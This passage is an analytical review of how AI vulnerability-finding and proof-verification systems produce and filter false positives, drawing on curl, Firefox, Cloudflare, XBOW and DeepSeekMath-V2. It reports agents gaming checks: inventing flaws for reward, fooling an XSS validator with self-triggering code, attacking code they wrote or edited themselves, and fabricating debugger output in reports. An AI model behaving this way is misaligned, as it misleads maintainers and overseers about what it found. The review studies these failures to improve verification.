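*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) describes a similar step that takes place while a model is still writing a proof. The model drafts and improves a solution, and a verifier then lists critical errors and gaps in the justification. Optionally, the model reviews this list and deletes items that are not real problems. It then revises the solution to address the remaining items, and the cycle repeats. The system accepts a solution only if it passes verification five times.

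With each of three models, the pipeline solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. When the same models picked the best of 32 attempts, they scored between 21% and 38%. This is a large gain, but the comparison does not control for compute. Huang and Yang also did not test the pipeline without the review step or count how many false and real items that step removed. They report from experience that the verifier seldom misses critical errors but sometimes flags steps that a mathematician would accept.

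A false finding also does less harm here than one sent to a software maintainer. If the model disagrees with a finding, its instructions encourage it to rewrite the passage so that the verifier will not misunderstand it again. This takes some computing time, but the rewriting may make the proof clearer.

### Making invented flaws unprofitable in training

A separate judge can also act during training, before anyone uses the finder. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier to list the problems in a proof and then give it a score *s*′. Experts had already scored the proof: *s* = 1 if it was complete, 0.5 if it had minor errors and 0 if it had a fatal one. Provided that the answer had the right format, the reward was

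1 − |*s*′ − *s*|.

This formula does not depend on whether the listed problems exist. If a proof has a fatal flaw and the verifier gives it 0 because of a different, imaginary flaw, the verifier still receives the full reward.

To close this loophole, Shao and colleagues trained a second model, the meta-verifier, on experts' grades of the first verifier's reports. It gives a report 0 if every flaw in it is invented or wrongly explained, 0.5 if only some are, and 1 if all are real and correctly explained and the score fits them. The verifier's new reward is the old one multiplied by this grade. The table shows the resulting rewards for a proof with a fatal flaw, assuming the meta-verifier makes no mistakes.

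| Verifier's report | Old reward | Meta-verifier's grade | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 0, names the real flaw | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score 0, names the real flaw and an invented one | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Score 0, names only an invented flaw | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Score 1, names no flaw | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last two rows have the same reward, so a verifier that is highly confident a proof is fatally flawed, but cannot find the flaw, loses nothing by inventing one. If the meta-verifier accepted one invented flaw in ten, inventing one would earn 0.1 on average, while reporting no flaw would earn 0. The incentive is better when the proof has only minor errors, because an invented flaw with the right score used to earn 1 and now earns 0, while a clean report earns 0.5. On a valid proof, a clean report earns 1 under either formula.

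The meta-verifier's instructions also require it to accept any report that lists no errors, even if the proof has obvious ones. Only the first part of the reward discourages missed defects.

After training with the new reward, the average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed equally accurate. The meta-verifier assigned those quality grades and had also supplied the reward, so the average would rise if the verifier invented fewer flaws or if it learned which invented flaws the meta-verifier accepts. Shao and colleagues do not report new expert grades that could distinguish the two. The steady accuracy suggests that the verifier did not start passing many more bad proofs, but it does not measure how many real flaws the reports named. The later version also trained on the experts' grades of reports, so the reward was not the only change.

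Kong and colleagues provide an independent check against experts' verdicts. They trained one verifier with a reward for the verdict alone and another with a reward that also depended on the reasons. On 94 held-out proofs, the second verifier rejected 72.1% of invalid proofs, compared with 67.3% for the first, and 33.9% of valid proofs, compared with 34.5%. These differences amount to a handful of proofs at most, and before either kind of training the model had rejected only 23.9% of valid proofs. Rewarding reasons therefore seems to have helped the verifier catch invalid proofs but not to have fixed its false rejections. The test scored only verdicts, so it could not show whether the verifier invented fewer flaws in its reports on invalid proofs. The grader that assessed the reasons could also compare each report with experts' notes, while the meta-verifier in DeepSeekMath-V2 had to determine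 whether a flaw existed without such notes.

Kong and colleagues also found that a verifier's false rejections can be very consistent. They ran the improved verifier described earlier eight times on each proof and rejected the proof if any run rejected it. If the runs' mistakes had been independent, the share of valid proofs rejected would have risen from 18.6% to about 81%, but it rose only to 20.6%. The runs nearly always rejected the same valid proofs, so running the verifier again would expose few of its false findings. The share of invalid proofs rejected rose from 77% to 85%, with eight times the computation.

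Shao and colleagues also trained their proof writer to assess its own work. When an earlier version wrote and assessed a proof in one reply, it tended to rate the proof correct even if the separate verifier could easily find flaws. The new reward weighted the proof at 0.76 and the self-assessment at 0.24. A writer that reports a fatal flaw and describes it correctly receives 0.24, while one that rates the same proof complete receives nothing. A writer that reports a nonexistent flaw in a correct proof loses the 0.24. The trained writer could identify its better proofs, but the project's own verifier judged which ones were better.

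### Making the defect happen

For software, a judge can often run the program instead of weighing an argument. One test overturned the false OpenSSL report that, according to Agarwal, more than 80 agents had endorsed. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* says that early audits, in which models such as GPT-4 only read the code, produced too many false positives to be practical. Later agents could write and run test cases, which let them dismiss suspected bugs they could not reproduce. The models had also improved a great deal by then, and Mozilla gives no false positive rate for either period.

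The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, counts a suspected defect as a finding only once someone other than its author can run a reproducer against the real code. *The triage is the product* (Baxevanis, 2026) explains that how confident the model sounds does not affect the reproducer.

Running commands helps less if the agent also interprets the result. In *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, a 2025 talk about the security company XBOW, Dolan-Gavitt shows an agent that tried to read a server's password file. A quoting mistake in its command made it read the file on its own machine instead, and the agent treated the contents as the server's.

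XBOW plants a long random string where no attacker should be able to read it, such as a file outside the website's public folder, a database or an internal server. If the agent returns the string, it must have gained access. Ordinary code compares the strings, so no model has to judge the finding. The agent's own machine does not contain the string, so the password-file mistake cannot happen.

Some tests use timing instead of a planted string. If an agent reports that it can inject commands into a database, the validator requires one request that makes the database pause for one second and another that makes it pause for five. It then sends both and times the replies. *Antiproof* (2026) uses a similar challenge, which the agent can pass only by demonstrating the capability an attacker would gain. People can then review one check per capability and one test environment per target, instead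 of every finding.

Stricter checks reduce false positives but can miss more real defects. To prove that an attacker can read any file on a server, XBOW could require a request that returns the system's password file, or a script that returns whatever file the validator specifies. The script is harder to fake, but according to Dolan-Gavitt, requiring it makes the validator miss more real flaws. Automatic checks are hard to write for some kinds of flaw, such as one that lets a user reach another user's records.

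Planted strings can also mislead, because some products are meant to reveal them. Software for home storage devices often lets the owner read every file on the device, so an agent that retrieves the string this way has used the product as intended.

XBOW attacked thousands of public software packages this way and had reported 174 vulnerabilities by the time of the talk, with about 650 more waiting. The talk does not compare this method with a model's own judgement at equal cost, or estimate how many real flaws the validators rejected.

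### Passing the check without the flaw

Agents sometimes satisfy a check in a way its designers did not foresee. One of XBOW's validators looked for cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run code in a visitor's browser. It opened a web address supplied by the agent and waited for a pop-up message. One agent supplied an address that was itself code telling the browser to show the pop-up, so the message appeared without involving the website. Dolan-Gavitt describes two more tricks against the same validator, and says that checks using planted strings are harder to trick because a random string is hard to guess.

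*PoC-Gym* (Gezgin, Das and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a reproducer passes without reaching the vulnerable code. Three coding agents, running on models from 2025, received descriptions of 20 known vulnerabilities in Java projects and had to write a reproducer for each. In the looser of two settings, a reproducer passed if it ran without crashing and printed a success message, which the agent was supposed to print only after confirming the attack's effect. Agents passed in 52 of 60 runs, but only 22 of those 52 reproducers reached the vulnerable code.

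In the remaining 38 runs, the agent had no reproducer that both passed and reached the vulnerable code, but 30 of these runs (79%) still passed. This is nearly the same as the 80% of false findings that the lenient self-judge approves in the running example, and the cause is similar, because the agent wrote the test of its own success. In one case, an agent wrote its own flawed routine for unpacking archives and attacked that instead of the project's routine. In another, an agent called the project's functions in the normal way to create the file that was meant to prove an attack.

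In the stricter setting, the reproducer also had to execute a line that a conventional analyser had flagged as suspicious. Only 21 (9%) of the 235 runs without a genuine reproducer passed. In the next table, each pairing of an agent with a vulnerability counts as one result.

| Check | Passed | Passed and reached the vulnerable code | Passed without reaching it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success message only | 52 | 22 | 30 |
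| Success message and suspicious line | 31 | 21 | 10 |

The stricter check removed two-thirds of the empty passes and lost almost no genuine ones. However, agents had up to five attempts per vulnerability with the stricter check (278 runs in total, compared with 60 in the other setting), and their prompts included the path to the suspicious line. With equal compute, the stricter check might have lost more genuine passes. Some of the passes counted as genuine may also be empty, because reaching the vulnerable code does not prove that the attack worked.

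The same trial gives a rough estimate of how many real defects a pipeline could discard by requiring a reproducer for each finding. All 20 vulnerabilities were real, and the agents had descriptions of them, but the 338 runs produced genuine reproducers for only 12. At that rate, the pipeline would keep 54 of the 90 real defects in the running example. Newer agents would probably do better.

A reproducer can also run the real code and still prove nothing. Baxevanis lists three cases that the Ethereum Foundation's team sees repeatedly:

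- The program crashes only in a version built for debugging. In the version that users run, the number that caused the crash wraps round to a small value and the program carries on.
- The reproducer builds an internal value by hand that no real input could produce, because earlier code rejects everything that would lead to it.
- A formal proof about the code succeeds, but the statement it proves is true whatever the code does.

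The second case would let a reproducer wrongly confirm the false buffer overflow in this report's opening example. A test that called the copying function directly with an overlong message would crash, because it would skip the earlier length check. A useful reproducer would have to send the message from outside, as an attacker would.

Well-designed execution checks can be precise. In *SmartPoC* (2025), a model adds checks to a program that tries to reproduce a suspected flaw in a smart contract, and the result of running the program determines whether the flaw is judged real. Experts agreed with more than 98% of the confirmations on each of two test sets. The paper still warns that a model may produce a passing exploit by redefining the functions it is supposed to attack.

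Forbidding agents to change the program prevents that trick, but the right rule depends on the threat. Firefox runs code from websites in a restricted process, and Mozilla wants to know whether an attacker who already controls that process could escape from it. Its agents may therefore alter the code that runs inside the restricted process, but nothing outside it. Mozilla also rates a memory error as serious by the kind of crash it causes, without requiring a working attack. This keeps real flaws that would be hard to exploit, but also some that nobody could exploit.

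### Cloudflare's pipeline

Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes a system that combines most of these methods. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, started with one long set of instructions that an agent followed in a single session. A single run found only about half of the bugs that several runs found together, and after about an hour the agent began to lose its earlier findings. Over about six weeks, the company turned each phase into a separate agent and stored the results in a database.

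First, some agents map the code and describe who might attack it and how. Other agents, called hunters, each look for one kind of flaw in one area. Before filing a finding, a hunter must identify the attacker and the boundary the attack crosses, which excludes claims such as "a user with permission to write to a database can write to it." The hunter must also supply a proposed fix and a reproducer. The reproducer must run against the original code because some agents had edited the source to make an exploit work, then reported the bug they had created.

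Ordinary code then confirms that the cited files exist and that the fix and the test parse as code. Next, a validator, which cannot file findings of its own, tries to disprove the finding. Findings that survive these checks go to a second system that runs on a different model. There, one agent merges duplicates, and another checks the company's settings and records to see whether an attacker could reach the flaw in the live service. A third agent applies the fix and checks that the reproducer, which failed before the fix, now passes. People review every fix before it goes into use.

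| Point in the pipeline | Findings |
|---|---|
| Proposed by the hunters | 20,799 |
| Left after validation | about 12,057 |
| After adding findings from another scanner | 13,841 |
| After removing 5,442 duplicates | 8,399 |
| After removing 1,154 that were misdirected or low-risk | 7,245 |

These numbers measure how much less people have to read, but not the false positive rate. The roughly 8,700 findings removed in the first step include those the validator disproved, but also duplicates, findings sent elsewhere and plausible findings that someone still needed to reproduce. In the second system, duplicates account for more than four-fifths of the removals. Cloudflare does not say how many of the final 7,245 findings were real.

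The validator's rejection rate fell from 40% to 11%, which Cloudflare attributes to hunters receiving better information about the code. A more lenient validator would also reject fewer findings, and people would have to judge a sample of the findings to determine which explanation is right. Cloudflare also says that using two different models makes the second judgement unbiased, but it does not test this, and the trials by Song and by Sion and April found no clear advantage in changing providers. Most of the computing budget goes to the hunters, and Cloudflare does not compare the system with a single-session agent given the same budget.

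Cloudflare declines to estimate how many real defects the pipeline misses, since nobody has a complete list of them. Agents can ask for tools they lack, and they had done so 25,472 times across 128 code repositories, which suggests that the reproducer rule could lose a fair number of real defects. One agent needed a machine running the FreeBSD operating system to confirm a flaw from end to end. The pipeline reruns such a task once somebody supplies what was missing. Without the rerun, a real finding could fail for lack of the right machine and look the same as a false one.

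Cloudflare could estimate the loss without a complete list of defects. It could put a few hundred of the findings that its validator disproved through a further review, as Galea Curmi and Wilde did with rejected findings, and count how many describe real defects.

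## Reports from real software projects

Only some people who send findings to software maintainers check them first. Curl has an unusually detailed public record of the reports it receives, because Stenberg publishes counts and verdicts.

### Curl's record

The curl project began paying for vulnerability reports in April 2019 through HackerOne, a platform that passes reports from outside researchers to software projects. The project stopped paying at the end of January 2026, as Stenberg announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). According to Agarwal, AI-generated submissions had by then pushed the share of reports that curl confirmed as vulnerabilities below 5%.

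Some of these reports were entirely made up. Stenberg (2026), in the slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, examines one that blamed a nonexistent function, described a crash that did not happen, and included fabricated output from a debugger, a tool for inspecting a running program. Debugger output that the finder pastes into a report deserves no more trust than the rest of its text until somebody runs the program, even though debugger output is usually more trustworthy than an argument.

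Even then, models also produced good reports. In the week to December 20, 2025, curl confirmed none of the twelve submissions it received on HackerOne, but Stenberg's weekly email of that date also mentions a stream of good reports, some of them sent by email. In his email of December 13, 2025, Stenberg wrote that AI-powered tools had found all three of the confirmed vulnerabilities then awaiting publication. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) reports that scans by tools such as AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI's Codex Security led to between 200 and 300 fixes in the eight to ten months before May 2026. The low confirmation rate on HackerOne therefore depended on who used the models and how, as well as on what the models could do.

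Fewer reports arrived after the payments ended, but Stenberg wrote in an email on February 12, 2026 that some "slop" (worthless AI output) had already reached the project's new GitHub inbox. The project returned to HackerOne on March 1, still without paying for reports (Stenberg, *curl security moves again*). In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that slop was no longer a problem. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and curl was confirming 15% to 16% of them as vulnerabilities, about the same share as in 2024. *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that by October, invented reports had practically disappeared and all of the hundreds of recent reports had involved AI to some extent.

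The confirmation rate leaves out much of the improvement because it counts only vulnerabilities. About another 43% of the reports that curl received earlier in 2026 described ordinary bugs, so nearly three in five identified a real problem. Stenberg mentioned in an email on April 11, 2026 that some others were about behaviour that curl's documentation had not explained clearly.

Better reports can also take longer to assess. A maintainer can dismiss a report about an invented function in minutes, but a plausible report takes hours to days, according to Stenberg's slides. The slides also include an example from the company Contrast Security, in which a $315 scan of a large business application produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, reviewing them would cost $128,000, or about $36 per finding, compared with about 9 cents per finding for the scan.

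When someone asked on social media what the project had changed before the quality rose, Stenberg, posting as bagder, replied that the tooling had changed and the project had not. But curl had stopped paying for reports a month earlier. The bounty had given people a reason to submit doubtful reports, because a report took almost no effort to produce and might earn money. Stenberg's explanation has some support from an informal poll, in which people from 27 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, reported the same trend. The end of curl's bounty cannot explain a change in those projects.

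### Five "confirmed" vulnerabilities

In May 2026 the curl project received a report from Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that only selected organisations could use at the time. Somebody with access had run it on about 178,000 lines of curl's code. According to the report, which Stenberg later published, helper agents read files in parallel, and the main session then inspected the source code again to verify every candidate defect before recording it. This is close to having one model find and judge defects in a single session.

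The report listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". After several hours of work, curl's security team accepted one as a vulnerability and rated it low severity. The team classed another as an ordinary bug. It classed the other three as false positives because they described shortcomings that curl already documents.

Rereading the source could not have exposed those three mistakes. The code probably did behave as the model described, so rereading it would confirm the findings whether or not the documentation covered that behaviour. Rereading the suspicious line in the overflow example has the same problem. To reject the findings, the model needed to check curl's documentation.

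The same report described about twenty bugs that the model did not classify as vulnerabilities, and Stenberg found barely any false positives among them. The model was therefore much better at recognising incorrect behaviour than at deciding whether it was a security problem. However, one vulnerability out of five claims is a very small sample, compatible with a long-run precision anywhere from about 1% to 72%. Stenberg does not say how many candidates the second inspection rejected, so the likelihood ratio of that check is unknown.

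### Forty-five claims from OSS-Scanner

Curl later enrolled in OSS-Scanner, the Anthropic service that sends findings to maintainers without human review. On November 5, 2026, the project received an email reporting 45 vulnerabilities. The scanner rated one as medium severity and 44 as low. It also listed 23 ordinary bugs, which the maintainers had not yet assessed when Stenberg published the results two weeks later.

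The maintainers accepted five of the 45 findings as vulnerabilities, including the one rated medium severity, which they downgraded to low. They classified 36 as ordinary bugs, three as not bugs, and one as completely wrong. Four of the 45 are therefore false positives if any real bug counts as correct, and 40 are if only vulnerabilities count.

| What the finding has to get right | False positives | Share of the 45 |
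|---|---|---|
| It is a vulnerability of the stated severity | 41 | 91% |
| It is a vulnerability | 40 | 89% |
| It is a defect of some kind | 4 | 9% |
| It is not completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

Whether the scanner did better than the people who usually send reports to curl depends on the definition of a false positive. Only 11% of its findings were confirmed as vulnerabilities, compared with 15% to 16% of the usual reports in the spring. But about 91% of its findings described a real problem, compared with nearly 60% of the other reports. Stenberg concludes that the scanner's reports were of high quality but much too often labeled bugs as vulnerabilities.

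Curl's maintainers had also raised their threshold for low-severity vulnerabilities, so they now treat some unlikely problems as ordinary bugs, where before they might have accepted them as vulnerabilities. An identical scan a year earlier could have had a confirmation rate above 11%. Any comparison of confirmation rates over time has this problem, including the one between 2024 and 2026.

The finding that was completely wrong described curl's correct approach as unsafe and proposed a replacement. A maintainer who trusted the finding and adopted the replacement would have introduced the vulnerability it described, besides losing the time spent reading it.

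The 41 real problems also created a lot of work. Some of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to study a long report and write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still unfixed after two weeks. Stenberg describes many of the problems as theoretical, meaning no user had ever run into them, and says curl may reconsider taking part if the findings remain this trivial.

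Little is known about how OSS-Scanner checks its findings. Anthropic accepts that some of the reports may be invalid, according to Engadget's *Anthropic now offers a free vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*. Curl received reproducers with the reports, so someone or something had probably tried to demonstrate the problems. But Stenberg, Engadget and Help Net Security do not mention a separate judge or say whether the finder reviews its own findings. In Claude Security, a different product, Claude critically reviews its own findings before a customer sees them, according to Anthropic. It is unclear whether OSS-Scanner does the same, so curl's results are not evidence for or against self-judging.

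A reproducer can show that a program misbehaves, but not whether the project regards that behaviour as a security problem. Anthropic acknowledges that its reports can overstate severity or get a project's security assumptions wrong. Maintainers can therefore tell the scanner which inputs an attacker might control and how to rate severity, though Stenberg does not say whether curl's maintainers had done so.

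Anthropic's dashboard lists 5,087 vulnerabilities reported to maintainers by November 2, 2026. Anthropic sent 3,225 of them (63%) directly, without review by an outside security firm, and warns on the dashboard that this group may contain false positives.

### Ten reviewers and one test

Agarwal used a system called Refute-or-Promote to search seven targets, including security libraries, compilers and the C++ standard, over 31 days in 2026. In the system's final version, agents called hunters propose findings, and each hunter must first explain why its finding might not be exploitable. Other agents then argue for and against the finding in fresh contexts. Some of the agents arguing against it see only the claim, not the argument for it. Findings that survive go to a practical test and then to a model from a different company.

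The false OpenSSL finding came from an earlier campaign, before the test was required. It concerned CMS, a format for encrypted messages. The sender encrypts the message with a one-off key, encrypts that key with the recipient's public key, and sends both. When the recipient's software decrypts the key, the key should be inside a fixed pattern of bytes called padding.

In 1998 the cryptographer Daniel Bleichenbacher showed how an attacker can exploit that expectation by sending many altered versions of the encrypted key and watching how the recipient's software responds. If the responses reveal which versions have valid padding, the attacker can gradually work out what the original contained.

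The agents wrongly believed that OpenSSL's responses revealed whether a message's padding was valid. They assumed that valid padding meant OpenSSL had recovered the real key, so it would behave differently than when the padding was invalid. That is true of the original message, but when an altered version happens to have valid padding, it contains a different key. The message then fails its integrity check, just as it does when the padding is invalid, so the attacker cannot tell the two cases apart. An agent in a fresh context compiled OpenSSL, ran test cases and got identical results for valid and invalid padding.

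Agarwal writes in some places that more than 80 agents endorsed this flaw, but that is the number of agents in the whole campaign. The detailed account says that ten dedicated agents, including a more capable arbiter, all confirmed it. If each agent had a 30% chance of accepting a false finding and they judged independently, all ten would accept one about six times in a million. But the agents shared an assumption that rereading was unlikely to correct, so their ten approvals were only slightly stronger evidence than one.

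The agents could have run the test much earlier. Agarwal suggests that they ran it late because the method came partly from work on the C++ standard, where reviewers can only reason about the text. The agent that refuted the flaw had both a fresh context and a test, so the case does not separate their effects, although Agarwal credits the test.

Reviewers in a fresh context sometimes corrected a shared mistake without running anything. Three agents working on wolfSSL, another cryptographic library, read the same specification and all got the order of some bytes wrong. A more capable agent that had not seen their discussion noticed the error. In the work on C++, however, several agents confirmed a deliberate design decision as a defect. The decision was recorded only in the list of changes between two versions of a proposal, so the text under review did not contain the evidence that refuted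 the finding, as with the documented behaviour in curl.

### A test that measured itself, and a real flaw rejected

A test in the wolfSSL campaign also produced a false positive. A reproducer was supposed to show that the library leaked information about a nonce, a number that a cryptographic program should use only once. But the reproducer also calculated the nonce, and it detected its own calculation instead of a leak from the library. Agarwal then added a rule that a reproducer must measure the target's behaviour. Agents in the trials described earlier made similar mistakes when they attacked code they had written themselves.

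Reviewers also unanimously rejected a real flaw in lcms2, a library that manages colours in images. A hunter had found an integer overflow, in which a calculated size becomes too large for the space that holds it. The reviewers voted not to report it because they believed an attacker would need a file of at least 174 megabytes and had no plausible way to deliver one. Another agent, asked instead to search for combinations of dimensions that would trigger the overflow, found one that needed only 4.8 kilobytes. The flaw later received a CVE, a public identifier for a vulnerability.

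The reviewers did not dispute that the overflow existed, but they rejected the finding because of an untested claim about the smallest possible trigger, which was wrong by a factor of about 36,000. The error was discovered only because a person overrode the verdict. A strict judge can therefore make the same kind of unsupported claim as a careless finder, but its mistakes usually go unnoticed because nobody investigates findings that the system has dropped.

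### How much the four in five rejections show

Agarwal's system rejected about 135 of roughly 171 candidates, or 79%. In the two campaigns that used the final procedure from the start, it rejected 25 of 30. If the hunters followed their instructions, they had already considered why each of those 30 might be wrong before reporting it. This suggests that a finder's own critique removes too few doubtful findings. But the rejection rate is not a false positive rate, because reviewers told to refute findings will also reject some real ones, and Agarwal did not measure how many.

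The surviving findings are not all confirmed either. About 36 candidates survived, and outsiders had accepted four CVEs and eight merged security fixes that had no CVE. Some of the others were still under review or awaiting disclosure. Reviewers lowered the severity of eight of the nine findings whose ratings they checked, which resembles curl's experience with OSS-Scanner.

It is hard to tell how many candidates each stage removed. Agarwal estimates that the first round of arguments removed 63% of the candidates and that the second removed 42% of the rest. That would leave about 37, so the practical test and the other company's model together could have removed only about one more. Yet Agarwal also attributes about five rejections to that model. The figures probably conflict because one person assigned the rejections to stages afterwards, combining campaigns that had used different procedures.

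Agarwal acknowledges that the procedure changed during the work, that the same experienced person ran every campaign, and that there was no ablation (an experiment that removes one part of a system to see what it contributes). The better results in later campaigns might therefore come from easier targets or a more practised operator. The individual cases are more convincing than the totals because each includes a specific mistake and the evidence that exposed it.

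### A hundred runs on the same kernel code

In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (2025), the security researcher Sean Heelan tested a much simpler system, OpenAI's o3 model without tools or other agents. The model examined ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. Heelan had already found a use-after-free there, an error in which a program uses memory it has released. Heelan ran two tests, 100 times each. The first gave o3 about 3,300 lines of code containing this flaw, and the second gave it about 12,000 lines, including the code for every command the server accepts.

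| Result with 3,300 lines | Count in Heelan's post |
|---|---|
| Found the known flaw | 8 |
| Reported no bug | 66 |
| False positive | 28 |

The counts add up to 102, and the post does not explain the difference. By these counts, 8 of the 36 reports were correct, so precision was about 22% and about 78% of the reports were false. Agarwal cites a false positive rate of about 28% for the same experiment, but that is the share of runs that produced a false report.

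Repeating the search makes the model more likely to find the flaw, but it also produces more false reports. At these rates, a developer would need 28 runs for a 90% chance of finding the flaw, and would also receive about eight false reports. Keeping only the findings that most runs agree on would not help, because fewer than one run in ten found the flaw.

Given 12,000 lines of code, o3 found the known flaw only once in 100 runs. While reading the other reports, Heelan noticed a similar, previously unknown flaw, which occurs when one connection logs a user off while another is still using the same session. A program that matched findings against the known flaw would have counted this one as a false positive. Heelan puts the ratio of signal to noise at about 1 to 50.

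The false reports also nearly hid a problem with Heelan's proposed fix for the original flaw. He had suggested clearing the pointer to the released memory, but the new report showed that another connection could use the pointer in the moment before the program cleared it. Some of o3's earlier reports had already pointed this out, while others contained the same mistake as Heelan's proposal. Heelan doubts that anyone would have read all of them carefully enough to notice, given how many were false.

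The prompt instructed o3 to prefer reporting nothing over reporting a false positive, but Heelan had not tested whether this helped. The experiment also did not include a repaired version of the code, so it did not measure how often o3 reports a flaw when there is none. No model judged the findings, so the results cover only the finder, and o3 is a fairly old model. In a reply to a comment, Heelan argued that a finder whose output is 99% nonsense can still be useful if something can reliably filter it.

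### Test cases in Firefox

In early 2026, Anthropic used Claude to scan nearly 6,000 of Firefox's C++ files and sent Mozilla 112 reports, according to Anthropic's account. Human researchers first validated one flaw and Claude's patch for it. Mozilla then invited Anthropic to send further findings in bulk without validating each one by hand. The reports included minimal test cases (short inputs that trigger the problem), and SC Media quotes Mozilla as saying that these let its team verify each issue quickly. Twenty-two of the flaws received CVEs, and some of the other test cases turned out to be unrelated to security.

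Mozilla then built its own system on its existing infrastructure for fuzzing, which feeds a program many unusual inputs to make it fail. Mozilla started with Claude Opus 4.6 and had people watch the agents work. Later it ran many agents in parallel, each searching one file. Mozilla says it basically told the model that there was a bug in a given part of the code and asked it to find the bug and build a test case.

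That instruction presupposes a bug, and similar wording made models report more false positives in the experiments on requests. Here the agent must also make the bug happen, and this demanding test makes it safer to use a prompt that encourages suspicion. If the code is sound, the agent should fail to produce a crash and can drop its suspicion before a developer sees a report.

The test works best when ordinary software can detect success. Mozilla uses AddressSanitizer, a tool that stops a program and reports an error when the program misuses memory. In *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox*, Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead told Help Net Security that the system filters out false positives very reliably if it has a clearly defined success condition, and that memory errors are especially easy to validate. The May scan of curl found no memory-safety vulnerabilities.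 Its five claims concerned other kinds of behaviour, which AddressSanitizer does not check, so a judge has to know what the software is supposed to do.

Mozilla fixed 271 bugs in Firefox 150 that Claude Mythos Preview had found, and rated 180 of them high severity. In total, Mozilla made 20 to 30 security fixes a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026. These totals show that the system finds many real defects, but they do not give its precision, because they leave out the findings that did not lead to a fix.

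Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation described a similar benefit from evidence that maintainers can run. He told Help Net Security that when a report includes a real exploit, an engineer can verify it right away. He also said that AI reports had been appalling about 18 months earlier, but that those from Anthropic were now as good as people's and sometimes better.

### What maintainers do not see

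Stenberg noted in April that people who send reports to curl rarely name the model or tool they used. Maintainers therefore usually cannot tell whether one agent found and approved a defect in a single session or several agents debated it first. They cannot tell from a reproducer either, because the agent that found the defect might have written and run it alone. The May scan is an exception because its method was published.

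The reports also leave out findings that nobody sent. In OSS-Scanner's case, 41 of 45 findings described real problems, but this does not show how well any internal judge worked. Curl's maintainers would have received the same 45 findings if the finder had proposed only those, with no judge, or if it had proposed 450, of which 45 were real, and a judge had kept 41 of the real ones and 4 of the 405 false ones. In the second case, the judge's approval would have had a likelihood ratio of about 92.

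Senders and maintainers also explain the improvement differently. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) credits better models, citing CyberGym, a benchmark on which models found under 20% of vulnerabilities at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. This is a rise in recall, which by itself would not stop a model from reporting defects that don't exist. Stenberg credits the tooling, which could mean both the models and the software around them. Mozilla explicitly credits both.

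Mozilla came closest to separating the two when it replaced Opus 4.6 with Mythos Preview in a system already running. It reports that the newer model was better at finding bugs, writing test cases and explaining the problem. But Mozilla also expanded the searches and refined its instructions over the same months. It published the number of bugs it fixed, but not how many of each model's suspected bugs the tests ruled out.
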